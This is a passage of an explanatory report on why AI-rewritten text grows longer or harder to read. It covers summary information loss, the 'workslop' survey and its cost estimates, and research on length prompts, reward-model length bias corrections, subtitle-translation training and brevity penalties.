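A reader can avoid reading a long text by asking a model for a summary, as Marta did. This saves time but can lose information. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of 100 fresh copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling each copy to share the important parts with the next. This resembles the repeated rewriting that Perez and colleagues studied, except that the instruction encourages the model to leave things out.

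One text was a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate three libraries. After 100 passes, it shrank to about 50 words. The researchers gave people either the original article or the final version and asked four factual questions. Readers of the original got 81% right, compared with 42% for readers of the final version. Most people in the second group knew the cost of the project and the level of public support. Almost none knew how many jobs it would create or which councilman had voted against it.

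In a separate test, people rated two short texts about artificial sweeteners, one full of hedges such as "tentative" and the other extremely assertive. After 100 passes, the average credibility rating rose from 3.78 to 4.42 out of 7 for the hedged text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the assertive one. People also found the relayed versions more trustworthy and convincing.

The credibility ratings and the factual questions concerned different texts, so these results don't show that readers trusted a text more while learning less from it. Readers of the shortened news article partly noticed the loss and rated it lower than the original on whether it gave enough information.

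The article shrank, so its missing facts are a result of cutting, not of length. Nobody sends an email through 100 models, but much of the loss happened early. A single summary could remove about half of the hedges, and some of the claims disappeared just as fast. In the original article, a councilman argued that the budget was likely to increase. A reader who relied on a summary might never learn that anyone had doubts.

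### Workslop

In the September 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues used "workslop" to mean AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to advance a task. The word spread quickly, along with some striking figures for what workslop costs.

The figures come from an online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, which the coaching company BetterUp ran with Stanford University's Social Media Lab in August and September 2025. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40% had received workslop in the previous month and that each incident took an average of two hours to resolve. It puts the cost at $186 a month per employee, and $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 people. BetterUp has a commercial interest in the problem, and one of its infographics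 about the survey also advertises its platform as a way to get better results from AI.

The $9 million appears to be an extrapolation from the survey answers:

$186 × 12 months × 10,000 employees × 40% ≈ $8.9 million

The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* opened with a summary that put the cost of rework at $9 million a year. The summary didn't mention the size of the company, and the figure didn't come from any company's accounts.

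The survey answers are also hard to reconcile. At an assumed wage of $45 an hour, $186 a month pays for about four hours, or two incidents. But respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work content they received was workslop, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*. If two incidents made up 15.4%, a worker would receive only 13 pieces of work content a month. Many desk workers get more emails than that in a day. Either respondents left out ordinary messages, or at least one estimate is far off.

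The two-hour figure also overstates the time that using AI adds, because colleagues' work takes time to deal with even when they don't use AI. Marie Boran's column *The fight against AI workslop* (2026) reports that the same researchers found workslop took only about 20 minutes more per piece to deal with than work done without AI. If that is right, and the cost is proportional to the time, the extra cost for the 10,000-person company would be about $1.5 million.

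A survey like this can show that many people believe they have received such work and resent it. Their estimates of how long they spent on it are unreliable, because people seldom time themselves and may remember the worst cases best. Respondents also often have to guess whether AI wrote the text, so the survey can't establish that it did.

The survey is even weaker evidence about length, because workslop can be short as well as long. According to AB magazine, workslop tends to be "overly long, hard to read or missing critical context". BetterUp's own examples include lengthy reports, but also "overly tightened summaries" and code without context. A two-line message can count as workslop if the recipient has to work out what it means.

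Fahn and Li point out that before AI, length and polish were imperfect but useful signs of effort. A colleague who sent ten careful pages had probably thought about the subject. Now that a model can produce ten pages in a minute, recipients may have to read further before they can tell whether the sender thought about the subject at all.

Some recipients object mainly to the sender's lack of effort. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9%, said AI moved work to the recipient instead of eliminating it. They had to verify claims or sort through unnecessary text that the sender had not reviewed. One objected to any coworker who "makes me do more work understanding what they're sending than they spent creating it". Some said they would also be more suspicious of the sender's later work.

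### Moving work from the writer to the readers

Niederhoffer and colleagues argue that workslop "transfers the effort from creator to receiver", as quoted by Gizmodo. The size of the transfer depends on how many people receive the text. Suppose a manager uses a model to write an announcement for 12 colleagues. The model saves her ten minutes, but the announcement takes each colleague two minutes longer to read than the one she would have written herself. At 230 words a minute, that is about 460 extra words. The overall loss is:

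12 readers × 2 minutes − 10 minutes saved = 14 minutes

With five readers, the time lost would equal the time saved. With 100, the group would lose more than three hours. The manager notices only the ten minutes she saved, and no colleague loses enough time to bother complaining, so she may never find out that the announcement wasted more time than it saved.

The calculation is different for an email to one person. Daniel's email was 109 words longer than the minimal version, so Marta would need about 28 more seconds to read it. Daniel should also spend about 37 seconds reading the model's 140 words before he sends them. Using the model saves time overall if it cut his writing time by more than about 65 seconds.

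If Daniel skips the check, he needs to save only 28 seconds, but the invented deadline stays in. Marta may plan her Thursday around figures Priya never promised, which could waste far more time than the padding.

The calculation also holds only if everyone reads the whole text. Many people will skim a long announcement, which saves time but makes them more likely to miss something. If one colleague overlooks a changed deadline on the second page, that could do more harm than all the extra reading.

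### What readers gain

Extra words can also save readers time. Suppose the manager's 460 extra words include an explanation that spares three colleagues from asking her a question. If each conversation would have taken five minutes of the colleague's time and five of hers, the explanation saves 30 minutes. The group then saves 16 minutes overall instead of losing 14.

The extra words in simplified radiology reports may well be worth the time, since laypeople found these reports much easier to understand. Drafted replies may offer similar benefits. In many of the studies that Guo and colleagues reviewed, AI replies scored at least as well as clinicians' replies for clarity and adequate information, and several studies found greater empathy in the AI replies. The Dartmouth researchers also found the models more thorough than doctors who were short of time. For example, a sentence telling a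 patient to call if they feel dizzy takes a few seconds to read and could matter a great deal.

One doctor in San Diego liked the drafts' empathic tone and said that "it makes me feel better sending it", while others found it "overly nice". Patients may value a kind sentence less if they think a model wrote it. When Ghafouri and Ferrara passed two emotional social media posts through 100 copies of Gemini, readers found the results much less genuine than the originals. A single draft that a doctor has edited should lose far less sincerity.

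Writers benefit too, and some of that benefit reaches their readers. Boran notes that people with dyslexia, or people writing in a second or third language, may use AI to write down what they already know. Some users of *PeerPen* said that easier writing made people more willing to respond at all. A wordy reply may be much better than none for someone asking for support.

Neither hospital study measured whether longer replies led to fewer follow-up messages, which could determine whether they save time overall. In the Dutch hospital, replies that kept a fair amount of the draft were 20 words longer than those written from scratch, which would take a patient about five seconds to read. Answering another message would take a clinician about 157 seconds. If the extra words prevented one follow-up in every 30 replies, clinicians would save about as much time as patients spent reading them.

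## Which fixes make rewritten text shorter?

The easiest fix is to tell the model how long the text should be. Developers can also correct the graders that favour long text, or train a model with a reward for short rewrites. Most tests of these fixes used summaries or answers to questions. The main exception is Bilibili's work on training a model to translate subtitles concisely.

### Asking for a length

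Retkowski and Waibel (2025), in *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization*, asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to summarise about 19,000 video transcripts at various lengths, without giving it any example summaries. They counted only exact matches as successes for sentence limits but allowed some margin for the other units.

| Request | Average result | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
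| 1 sentence | 1.01 sentences | 99% |
| 8 sentences | 7.9 sentences | 85% |
| 50 words | 50 words | 80% |
| 100 words | 98 words | 84% |
| 200 words | 170 words | 27% |
| 150 characters | 269 characters | 7% |
| 50 tokens | 136 tokens | 1% |

Vague requests for brevity had a modest effect. Without mention of length, the summaries averaged 162 words. Asking for a "concise" summary cut the average to 133 words, and asking for a "short" one cut it to 127. Asking for a "long" one raised it to 343.

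Limiting the number of sentences shortens text less than proportionally, because the model makes each sentence longer. One model's one-sentence summaries averaged 50 words, while the sentences in its eight-sentence summaries averaged 22.

Stating a 150-character limit as 24 words raised the success rate from 7% to 52%. The researchers also told the model how long its summary was and asked for a revision. When they generated several revisions and kept the one closest to the target length, the success rate for 200-word summaries rose from 27% to 88%. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated summaries revised once about as highly as the originals.

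A summary can meet a length limit by leaving things out, which a rewrite usually shouldn't do. These success rates therefore don't show how well a model can shorten a text while keeping all its content.

A target length can also cause padding, as it did when Bob asked for four paragraphs. The content of Daniel's note fits in 31 words, so a 100-word email would need 69 words of padding. An upper limit, such as "at most 50 words", avoids this problem.

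### Helping models keep count

Models may miss a length target because they lose track of how much they have written. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to estimate the length of their own summaries. The errors were larger for longer summaries.

The researchers gave the models a word counter like the ones people use. At the end of each sentence, a program paused the model and inserted the number of words so far. When Qwen3-8B summarised US government reports in 100 to 400 words, this cut the average length error from 61 words to 21. The quality score, given by another model, barely changed, from 4.95 to 4.93.

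The count worked less well on general questions. The average error fell from 46 words to 21, but the quality score also fell, from 8.06 to 7.50. Xiao and colleagues found that the model sometimes kept writing until it reached the target, regardless of the effect on the answer. Fine-tuning on examples that included the counts reduced the error to 14 words and restored the quality score to 8.07.

To create these examples, the researchers asked the model for answers of random lengths, but it often missed the target. They then changed each request to roughly the length the model had written, so every example showed a target being met. The method needs control over how the model generates text, and the pauses could slow down a service that handles many requests at once.

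A prompt alone can get a model to count words. The prompt in *Plan-and-Write* (Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag, 2025) told models to number each word of a draft and then write the same words out as a paragraph. Six models summarised one document, Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders, at eight lengths from 20 to 5,000 words.

The results varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average deviation from the target fell from 14% to 9%, while Mistral Large's rose from 33% to 35%. Llama 3.1 70B was already within 4% of the target with a plain request. A second prompt included an instruction to outline the main points before writing and counting. It gave the best result only for Claude 3 Haiku, where it beat the better of two plain requests by one percentage point, which is weak evidence that planning the structure helps.

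The outlining prompt did worse on stories, where a plain request came closer to the target for five of the six models. In a separate test with Qwen 2.5, the new prompts took 57% longer to run than plain ones.

### Training models to respect a limit

An earlier approach trained models on requests that state a length limit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, began by measuring how often existing models exceeded such limits. The limit for each question was the length of the shortest answer from three leading models. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded it 49% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 37%.

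The researchers then took pairs of answers that people had ranked and added length limits to the questions. Suppose the better answer has 200 words and the worse one has 80. The better answer still wins with a limit of 210 words, but loses with a limit of 120 because it is too long. Training on both versions teaches the model that the limit overrides the original preference.

A large Llama 2 model broke the limit 65.8% of the time after ordinary training on the ranked pairs, but only 7.1% of the time after training with the added limits. The second rate stayed below 10% even when the researchers cut the limits to a tenth of their original size.

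The training taught the models to follow a length limit, but it didn't reliably shorten answers to questions without one. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the average length for two models (188 words to 158 and 308 to 285) but increased it for two others (211 to 220 and 218 to 242).

Companies can guide response length for those users with a system prompt, an instruction that applies to every conversation. Claude 3's system prompt asked for concise responses to very simple questions and thorough ones to more complex questions. The researchers knew of no systematic evaluation of such prompts.

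### Taking length out of the comparison

The usual length of a model's answers also depends on how developers grade them. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with a baseline model's answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that length strongly affects the result. GPT-4 Turbo was the baseline, so its normal answers had a win rate of 50% by definition. Its win rate rose to 64% when the researchers asked it for as much detail as possible and fell to 23% when they asked it to be concise.

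To correct for this, they fitted a formula to the judge's choices. In simplified form:

log-odds of winning = model + φ × tanh(d) + request

The first term is the model's strength relative to the baseline, the middle term is the effect of length, and the last allows for some requests being harder for the baseline than others. In the middle term, d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation, and φ is the weight the judge gives to it. Because tanh levels off, making an already long answer longer adds little.

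After fitting the formula, the researchers delete the length term and recalculate the win rate to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose the model term is −0.2, φ is 0.5, d is 1 and the request term is 0. The log-odds are −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.18, so the model wins about 55% of the time. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.2 and the win rate is 45%, so the model won more than half the comparisons only because its answers were longer.

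With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 42% with the concise prompt to 52% with the detailed one. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But Arena's voters also tend to favour longer answers, so agreement with them doesn't prove the corrected score is free of length bias. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* could still move one model's corrected score between 23% and 29% by varying the length limit.

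The correction doesn't shorten text by itself, but it gives developers less reason to prefer wordy models. Like Chatbot Arena's style control, it may also give answers less credit for useful detail that makes them longer.

### Correcting the reward model

To change what a model writes, developers have to correct the scores used in training. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each word or token, which assumes the bias grows steadily with length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) instead measured how the bias varies with length.

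They first trained an ordinary reward model without correcting its length bias. Next, they trained a much smaller model to predict the reward from an answer's length alone. Finally, they trained the reward model further to pick the answers people preferred while keeping its scores as unrelated as possible to the small model's predictions. In this last stage, they alternated between training the two models every eight steps, so the small model could detect any remaining bias.

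The reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. This could help explain why short texts grow and long ones don't. But the data were dialogues, and the curve could be different for rewritten text.

The researchers used the reward models to relabel 8,000 pairs of answers and trained language models on the new labels. The table shows the average length of these language models' answers in tokens.

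| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 254 | 267 |
| With a fixed penalty per token | 227 | 250 |
| With the fitted correction | 174 | 189 |

The fitted correction shortened answers by about 30% and slightly raised their win rates when GPT-4 compared them with answers from the same models before this training. The win rate rose from 62% to 67% for Qwen and from 60% to 62% for Gemma.

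The correction made the Qwen reward model recognise the better answer less often when it was the longer one (74%, down from 81%) and more often when it was the shorter one (66%, up from 57%). Overall accuracy hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer some longer answers, so the ideal correlation between length and reward may not be zero.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, asked whether an answer's score would change if only its length changed. Testing this directly would require a shorter but otherwise identical version of each answer, which is hard to produce, so they used a weaker test. If length has no effect on the score, short and long answers should have similar distributions of scores.

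One method sorts answers into groups by length and adds a penalty to the reward model's training whenever the groups' scores differ. A version of it applies the penalty separately to the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected. This is sensible because it lets long answers score higher overall if people preferred more of them.

Stronger penalties made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. Language models trained with the corrected reward also tended to beat those trained with an ordinary reward and a length penalty. Wang and colleagues show these results only in plots and don't give the average answer length, so their method is hard to compare with the fitted correction.

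A third way is to change the examples used to train reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who had found that reward models often prefer wordy answers, took existing pairs of answers and had GPT-4o pad the rejected one. They then trained reward models to prefer the originally chosen answer over the padded one. They made similar pairs for lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with most people in 32.5% of comparisons, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (by 22.8 percentage points) and jargon (by 17.1), but by only 3.4 points for length. It rose for lists, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection.

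The design of the pairs may have limited the effect on length. The inflated answer was already the worse one, so a reward model could often pick the better answer without learning anything about padding. A stricter pair would compare an answer with a padded version of itself. For Daniel's note, the 31-word email would rank above a version with the same facts and two apologies.

The researchers didn't train a language model with the corrected reward models, so their study doesn't show whether answers would become shorter. *RM-Bench* (2024) gives some indirect evidence that they might. It tested how often reward models preferred a concise good answer to a wordy bad one. Language models trained with the reward models that did best on this test gained more when AlpacaEval controlled for length, which suggests that they relied less on long answers.

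### Training a model to translate briefly

*HOMURA* is the closest case of training a model to keep converted text short. The Bilibili team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to translate Chinese subtitles within a set number of syllables.

The target for each Chinese syllable was 0.8 to 0.9 syllables in English, 0.9 to 1.0 in German and 1.0 to 1.1 in Spanish. The team set these ranges below the ratios it expected from the languages alone, to leave room for fast speech and synchronisation. The model therefore had to condense the content as well as avoid padding.

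The training used 70,000 subtitle lines and repeated these steps:

1. The model writes 16 translations of a line.
2. A program counts the syllables in each translation and gives a length reward of 1 if the ratio is within the target range, and less if it is outside.
3. Other models check whether the translation keeps the meaning and reads well, and give a quality reward.
4. The GRPO algorithm uses the combined rewards to update the model.

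The total reward weights length and quality equally:

reward = 0.5 × length reward + 0.5 × quality reward

The team tried two kinds of quality reward. In the first, DeepSeek-V3 translated the result back into Chinese, and a program measured how close the meaning was to the original. DeepSeek-V3 also checked the grammar and readability. In the second, the team trained a separate model to reason through similar checks. It gave a score of 1 if the translation passed both the meaning and quality checks, and 0 otherwise.

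Very short lines needed a wider range because syllables come in whole numbers. A four-syllable Chinese line would need between 3.2 and 3.6 English syllables, and no whole number falls in that range. The team lowered the minimum for lines shorter than average. If the average is 12 syllables, the new minimum for the four-syllable line is about 2.2, so a three-syllable translation gets full marks. With a fixed range, the average length swung widely during training.

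The table compares translations into English. The trained model is the version with the reasoning-based quality reward. "Core events kept" is the share of lines that kept every main event after translation into English and back.

| Model | Syllable ratio | In target range | Core events kept | Accuracy rating | Completeness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.36 | 22% | 94.3% | 4.91 | 4.98 |
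| Claude Opus 4.1, told to be brief | 0.85 | 46% | 90.7% | 4.42 | 4.93 |
| GPT-5 | 1.33 | 23% | 94.7% | 4.96 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5, told to be brief | 0.94 | 54% | 92.8% | 4.42 | 4.87 |
| Trained model | 0.85 | 90% | 92.5% | 4.85 | 4.93 |

Telling Claude to be brief produced the same average ratio as the training did. But the trained model hit the range about twice as often, and people rated its translations as more accurate. It also used less computation, generating about 10 tokens per line. GPT-5, when told to be brief, generated about 2,000, nearly all of them hidden reasoning.

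When speech synthesisers read the translations aloud, those from models without a limit ran 32% over the available time, while those from the trained model ran a median of 2% over.

The trained model lost some meaning. The share of its lines that kept all the core events was about two percentage points lower than for Claude or GPT-5 without a limit. In German and Spanish, the share was 86%, compared with 88 to 90% for the models without a limit. This test may overstate how well the trained model keeps meaning, because the test and the training reward both check meaning by translating back into Chinese. The human ratings are better evidence, but they cover only English.

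The team also tried a reward that kept rising as translations got shorter. The model settled at a ratio of about 0.49 and kept all the core events in 81% of lines. When the team set a target of 0.3 to 0.4, the ratio went back up to 0.56. The team considers 0.49 the practical limit for translating Chinese into English. It may instead be the point where this quality reward outweighed the length reward, or where the training stopped working well.

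### A penalty that starts above a target ratio

HOMURA penalises translations that are too short as well as too long, because dubbing has to fill a fixed time. An email has no minimum length if it contains everything the reader needs. A suitable reward would subtract a penalty only above a target length ratio:

reward = quality − λ × max(0, length ratio − target)

Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, λ is 0.1 and the target is 1.5. The table applies these values to three versions of Daniel's 25-word note. The quality scores are made up to reflect a grader that slightly favours longer text.

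| Version | Words | Length ratio | Quality | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal email | 31 | 1.24 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Padded email | 140 | 5.60 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Email without the draft or Priya's figures | 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The minimal email gets the highest reward. It has no penalty to reduce, so leaving out the draft and Priya's figures would only lower its quality score.

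A flat penalty of 0.002 per word would also favour the minimal email, but it would cause problems with longer sources. A faithful rewrite of a 2,000-word report would lose 4 points, while the minimal email would lose 0.06. This difference matters less if training compares only versions of the same source, as GRPO does, but the penalty would still encourage omissions. Suppose the report makes 100 equally important points in 20 words each. Dropping one lowers the quality score by 0.01 and saves 0.04 in penalties, so the model gains with each point it leaves out.

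With the target ratio, the faithful report has a ratio of 1 and no penalty. Dropping a point costs 0.01 and saves nothing.

The length target has to suit the kind of rewriting. A target of 1.5 would penalise the 29-word explanation of the haemangioma, even if it helps the patient. Developers could base the target on good rewrites by people for the same kind of reader, as Condrey did with Cochrane's plain-language summaries.

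The penalty also can't detect invented claims, so the quality score has to. For example, the minimal email is six words below the limit, so a rewrite could add "Priya should send them by Wednesday" without triggering the penalty.

### Comparing the fixes

The table lists the fixes with usable measurements. Some make text shorter, while others only bring it closer to a target length.

| Fix | Effect on length | Effect on content | Main cost | Tested on |
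|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a "concise" text | 162 to 133 words | Not measured | Almost none | Video summaries |
| Inserting a running count | Average error from 61 to 21 words | Quality score from 4.95 to 4.93 | Special software, pauses | Summaries of reports |
| Training on length limits | Limits broken 7% of the time instead of 66% | Similar quality when no limit applied | Retraining | General requests |
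| Correcting the reward with a fitted curve | 254 to 174 tokens | Win rate from 62% to 67% | Retraining two models | General requests |
| Rewarding a target syllable ratio | Ratio of 0.85, compared with 1.29–1.41 for large models | Core events kept in 92.5% of lines, compared with 94–95% | Retraining, separate quality checks | Subtitle translation |

A word limit is the obvious first fix to try for people who use a model without training it. They can count the words and ask for a revision if the text is too long. The evidence that this works for rewriting is mixed. Javorský and colleagues found that asking for a translation of the same length had little effect, but Bilibili's instructions shortened Claude's English translations by more than a third. Much of the difference is probably because Javorský and colleagues used models without instruction tuning.

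A length limit doesn't specify which words to remove. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, gpt-5-mini kept an essay close to its original length when told to, but replaced much of the wording. Asking for specific cuts may therefore be safer. Daniel could tell the model to keep his facts, add none, and leave out the apology.

Developers who want shorter rewrites by default need to change how the model is trained. The fitted correction produced the largest measured cut in answer length when the request didn't specify one, but it treats an answer of a given length the same whether the source was a two-line note or a ten-page report. HOMURA's reward accounts for the source, and its results show a small model can learn to compress a conversion with little loss. Extending it to emails would require a different target for each kind of document and reader, and a check for invented facts.

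## Can training for brevity make text harder to read?

A model that loses reward for every extra word may drop words that the reader needs. Suppose it squeezes Daniel's note into this:

> Supplier-visit Thursday budget review clash. Friday 10? Draft attached, section 3 figures Priya-pending.

This version has 13 words, compared with 31 in the minimal email, and keeps all the facts. But Marta has to work out which of the first five words belong together, and whether Priya owes the figures or is waiting for them.

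Many people feel that AI text has recently become harder to understand. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) presents evidence that recent models overuse wording that slows readers, and that training for brevity can cause this. The study did not test any readers.

### Wording that slows readers

Rewritten essays tend to have longer words, but Clark and colleagues looked mainly at how words fit together. The table gives examples from the models they studied, with plainer versions.

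| Feature | Model's wording | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped "that" | "the papercut people feel day-to-day" | the papercut that people feel day-to-day |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | something that generates soundtracks for horror films |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | put it in your calendar |
| A thing doing what people or animals do | "where this asymmetry bites" | where this asymmetry causes a problem |
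| Rare word pair | "Every behavioral test was verified red" | Every behavioural test failed |
| Linked words far apart | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords" | You learn no chords while the guitar sits in the corner |

Without "that", "papercut people" briefly looks like a phrase, and the reader may have to start the sentence again. Stacked nouns cause similar trouble because nothing marks which ones belong together, as in the old headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim", cited by Clark and colleagues. A noun used as a verb, or an object described as biting, can also make a reader reinterpret the sentence. Rare word pairs are slow to read because they are hard to predict.

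In the guitar sentence, eight words separate "guitar" from its verb, "teaches". Grodner and Gibson (2005) found in two experiments that people read more slowly when more words separated a word from those it depends on.

The dropped "that" belongs to an object relative clause, which describes a noun that is the object of the clause's verb. These clauses are often hard to read even with "that". *Comprehension and Eye Movements in the Processing of Subject- and Object-Relative Clauses* gives the example "The fisherman that the hiker passed carried the heavy gear". Some researchers think these clauses are hard because they burden memory, and others think it is because they are rare. *How language production shapes language form and comprehension* argues that readers find sentence structures easy when speakers use them often. If so, people may get used to the way models write. *AI writing has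 become harder to read. This is why* (2026), on the Physics arXiv Blog, suggests the same but adds that dense text will eventually exceed what working memory can hold.

Not every instance is difficult. The count also includes "the job you hate", which most people would read without noticing anything unusual.

### Comparing models with people and paraphrases

The researchers studied 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and three from Olmo 3. The small models did no coding, and the two base models wrote only essays.

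| Setting | Models | Model texts | Human texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 120 conversations, up to 12 turns each | Film and television subtitles |
| Coding | 9 | 45 sessions fixing bugs in public projects | Posts on Stack Exchange |
| Essays | 14 | 980 essays on seven topics | 2,934 highly rated essays by US school students |

Subtitles and chatbot replies differ in content as well as style, so the researchers also paraphrased each model's text by machine-translating every sentence into Japanese and back. This roughly kept the meaning but replaced much of the wording. If a feature was rarer in the paraphrase, the model could probably have written the same thing without it.

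Across all three settings, text from nearly all the frontier models had more rare word pairs than its paraphrase. Nouns used as verbs, things described as acting like people, and omitted "that"s were also mostly more common in the models' text. Object relatives with "that" were less common, which suggests that the models tend to leave the word out.

Translation alone is unlikely to explain the result. It tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so it could remove rare pairs from almost any text, but the text from the Llama models and the Olmo base model changed little.

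The effects were smaller in essays, where stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models and translation left linked words as far apart as before or slightly farther. Clark and colleagues suspect that long exchanges encourage compression. Turning one note into an email is more like writing an essay on request than having a long exchange, so the problem may be milder in rewriting.

In essays, all nine frontier models used more rare word pairs than people did and more often described things as acting like people. The researchers did not measure these features in the human chat and coding texts. Professional writers may use more of them than school students do. Most of the nine models also strung more nouns together and put grammatically linked words farther apart than people did, and in chat they used more object relative clauses without "that", such as "the book she read".

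Newer models aren't always denser. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons across seven measures and three settings. In eight of them, the uncertainty ranges did not overlap. The Physics arXiv Blog concludes that developers can choose to train for readability. The result shows that the trend can reverse, but it doesn't show what Anthropic changed or whether the company was trying to make the text easier to read.

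### Why an optional word can help

The theory of uniform information density may explain why people often keep words they could drop. It proposes that people prefer to spread information, measured as surprisal, evenly through a sentence. Levy and Jaeger's *Speakers optimize information density through syntactic reduction* tested the theory on sentences such as "How big is the family (that) you cook for?"

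Without "that", the word "you" tells the listener both that a clause about the family has begun and what its subject is:

surprisal of "you" = −log P(a clause begins) − log P("you", given that a clause begins)

The first part of this information arrives one word earlier when "that" is included. Speakers in recorded phone conversations said "that" more often when the next word would otherwise have been hard to predict.

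Jaeger (2010), in *Redundancy and reduction*, found a similar pattern in the use of "that" after verbs. People tend to say "I guess it's late" but "I worry that it's late". In the same kind of recordings, a clause followed "guess" 62.3% of the time and "worry" 3.2% of the time. The arrival of a clause therefore carried about 0.7 bits of information after "guess" and about 5 bits after "worry". Of the verbs Jaeger studied, "guess" was the least likely to come with "that" and "worry" the most likely.

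The extra "that" in the second sentence adds no facts, but it may help the listener. A penalty on every token would encourage a model to drop "that" after both verbs.

Whether spreading information evenly saves reading time depends on how reading time grows with surprisal. Suppose two words carry 8 bits between them. If reading time grows with the square of surprisal, an uneven split of 6 and 2 bits takes 36 + 4 = 40 units of time, and an even split takes 16 + 16 = 32. If reading time grows in proportion to surprisal, both splits take 8 units. Shain and colleagues found roughly proportional growth, which would mean that an even spread saves no time, although it could still prevent misunderstandings. But Juzek (2024), in *Signal Smoothing and Syntactic Choices*, cites another large study in which reading time grew faster than proportionally.

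Juzek also questions whether the theory explains people's choices in general. He took 936 English sentences covering nine kinds of optional wording and paired each with an alternative version. Two measures of evenness identified the original sentence 53% and 52% of the time, while always picking the more common construction would have been right 55% of the time.

The evidence is stronger for "that" than for most other choices, but people who use it may still not be thinking of the listener. Jaeger found that speakers also used "that" more often around pauses and stumbles, so saying it may give them time to plan the rest of the sentence.

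### A length penalty in a small model

To test whether a penalty could make a model drop such words, Clark and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn structured records of events into sentences. This conversion is closer to rewriting than the tasks in most training experiments. One record listed an event (mail), the person doing it (he), the recipients (the kids) and the object (a book). Both "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" were correct.

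A sentence earned 1 point if it was correct and in the right format, minus a penalty λ for each token:

reward = correct (1 or 0) − λ × tokens

The researchers used GRPO without dividing by answer length, so dividing by length can't explain the results. They tried no length penalty and three length penalties from 0.01 to 0.1 per token. They ran each version with and without a KL penalty, three times each. The table shows the effect of the length penalty without a KL penalty.

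| Shorter version | Longer version | In training? | Effect of the length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| the book the professor wrote | the book that the professor wrote | Yes | Almost always shorter |
| knew the answer was wrong | knew that the answer was wrong | Yes | Almost always shorter |
| gave his wife a gift | gave a gift to his wife | Yes | Almost always shorter |
| was sure the door was locked | was sure that the door was locked | No | Shift towards shorter |
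| so we could follow along | so that we could follow along | No | Shift towards shorter |
| the old house's roof | the roof of the old house | No | Shift towards shorter |
| ate all the cookies | ate all of the cookies | No | Already nearly always shorter |
| left early to catch the train | left early in order to catch the train | No | No shift |
| a falling branch hit it | it was hit by a falling branch | No | No shift |

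For the two trained constructions with an optional "that", the model produced the shorter version more than 98% of the time, even with the weakest penalty. This preference extended to other uses of "that", but of the four less similar constructions, only the possessive (as in "the house's roof") shifted. The model had therefore not learned a general rule to save tokens.

A KL penalty slowed the change. If both versions are correct, the best possible result of training follows this rule:

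new odds of the shorter version = old odds × e^(λΔ ÷ β)

Here Δ is the number of tokens saved and β is the weight of the KL penalty, which was 0.04. With λ at 0.1, saving one token multiplies the odds of the shorter version by e^2.5, or about 12. A model that had used each version half the time would then use the shorter one 92% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it would do so 56% of the time. Without a KL penalty, only the amount of training limits the shift.

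The runs with neither penalty complicate the result. In some, the model ended up never choosing the shorter version, and in others it always did. Training without a KL penalty could therefore be enough to make the model choose the same way every time, with the length penalty determining which version it chose.

None of the shorter sentences in the table is hard to read. The model's fault was that, unlike people, it no longer varied its choice with the context. The experiment also provides little evidence about stacked nouns or nouns used as verbs, because the model had to copy each phrase from the record and keep its verb.

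### Does this explain commercial models?

Clark and colleagues suspect that similar pressures shape commercial models. Human feedback tends to reward long answers, whereas RLVR rewards correct answers even if people find them hard to follow. If the model can also process only a limited number of tokens, training can favor packing more information into each one.

The Olmo models provide some support. The instruction-trained model's text differed from the paraphrases more than the base model's did, and the reasoning model's text differed most, resembling that of the frontier models. But these versions probably learned from different examples as well as different rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLVR.

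RLVR alone doesn't reward short text, so the pressure to compress would have to come from something else, such as a length penalty. The experiment shows that such a penalty can change a model's grammar, but it doesn't show that this happened in Claude or GPT-5.6.

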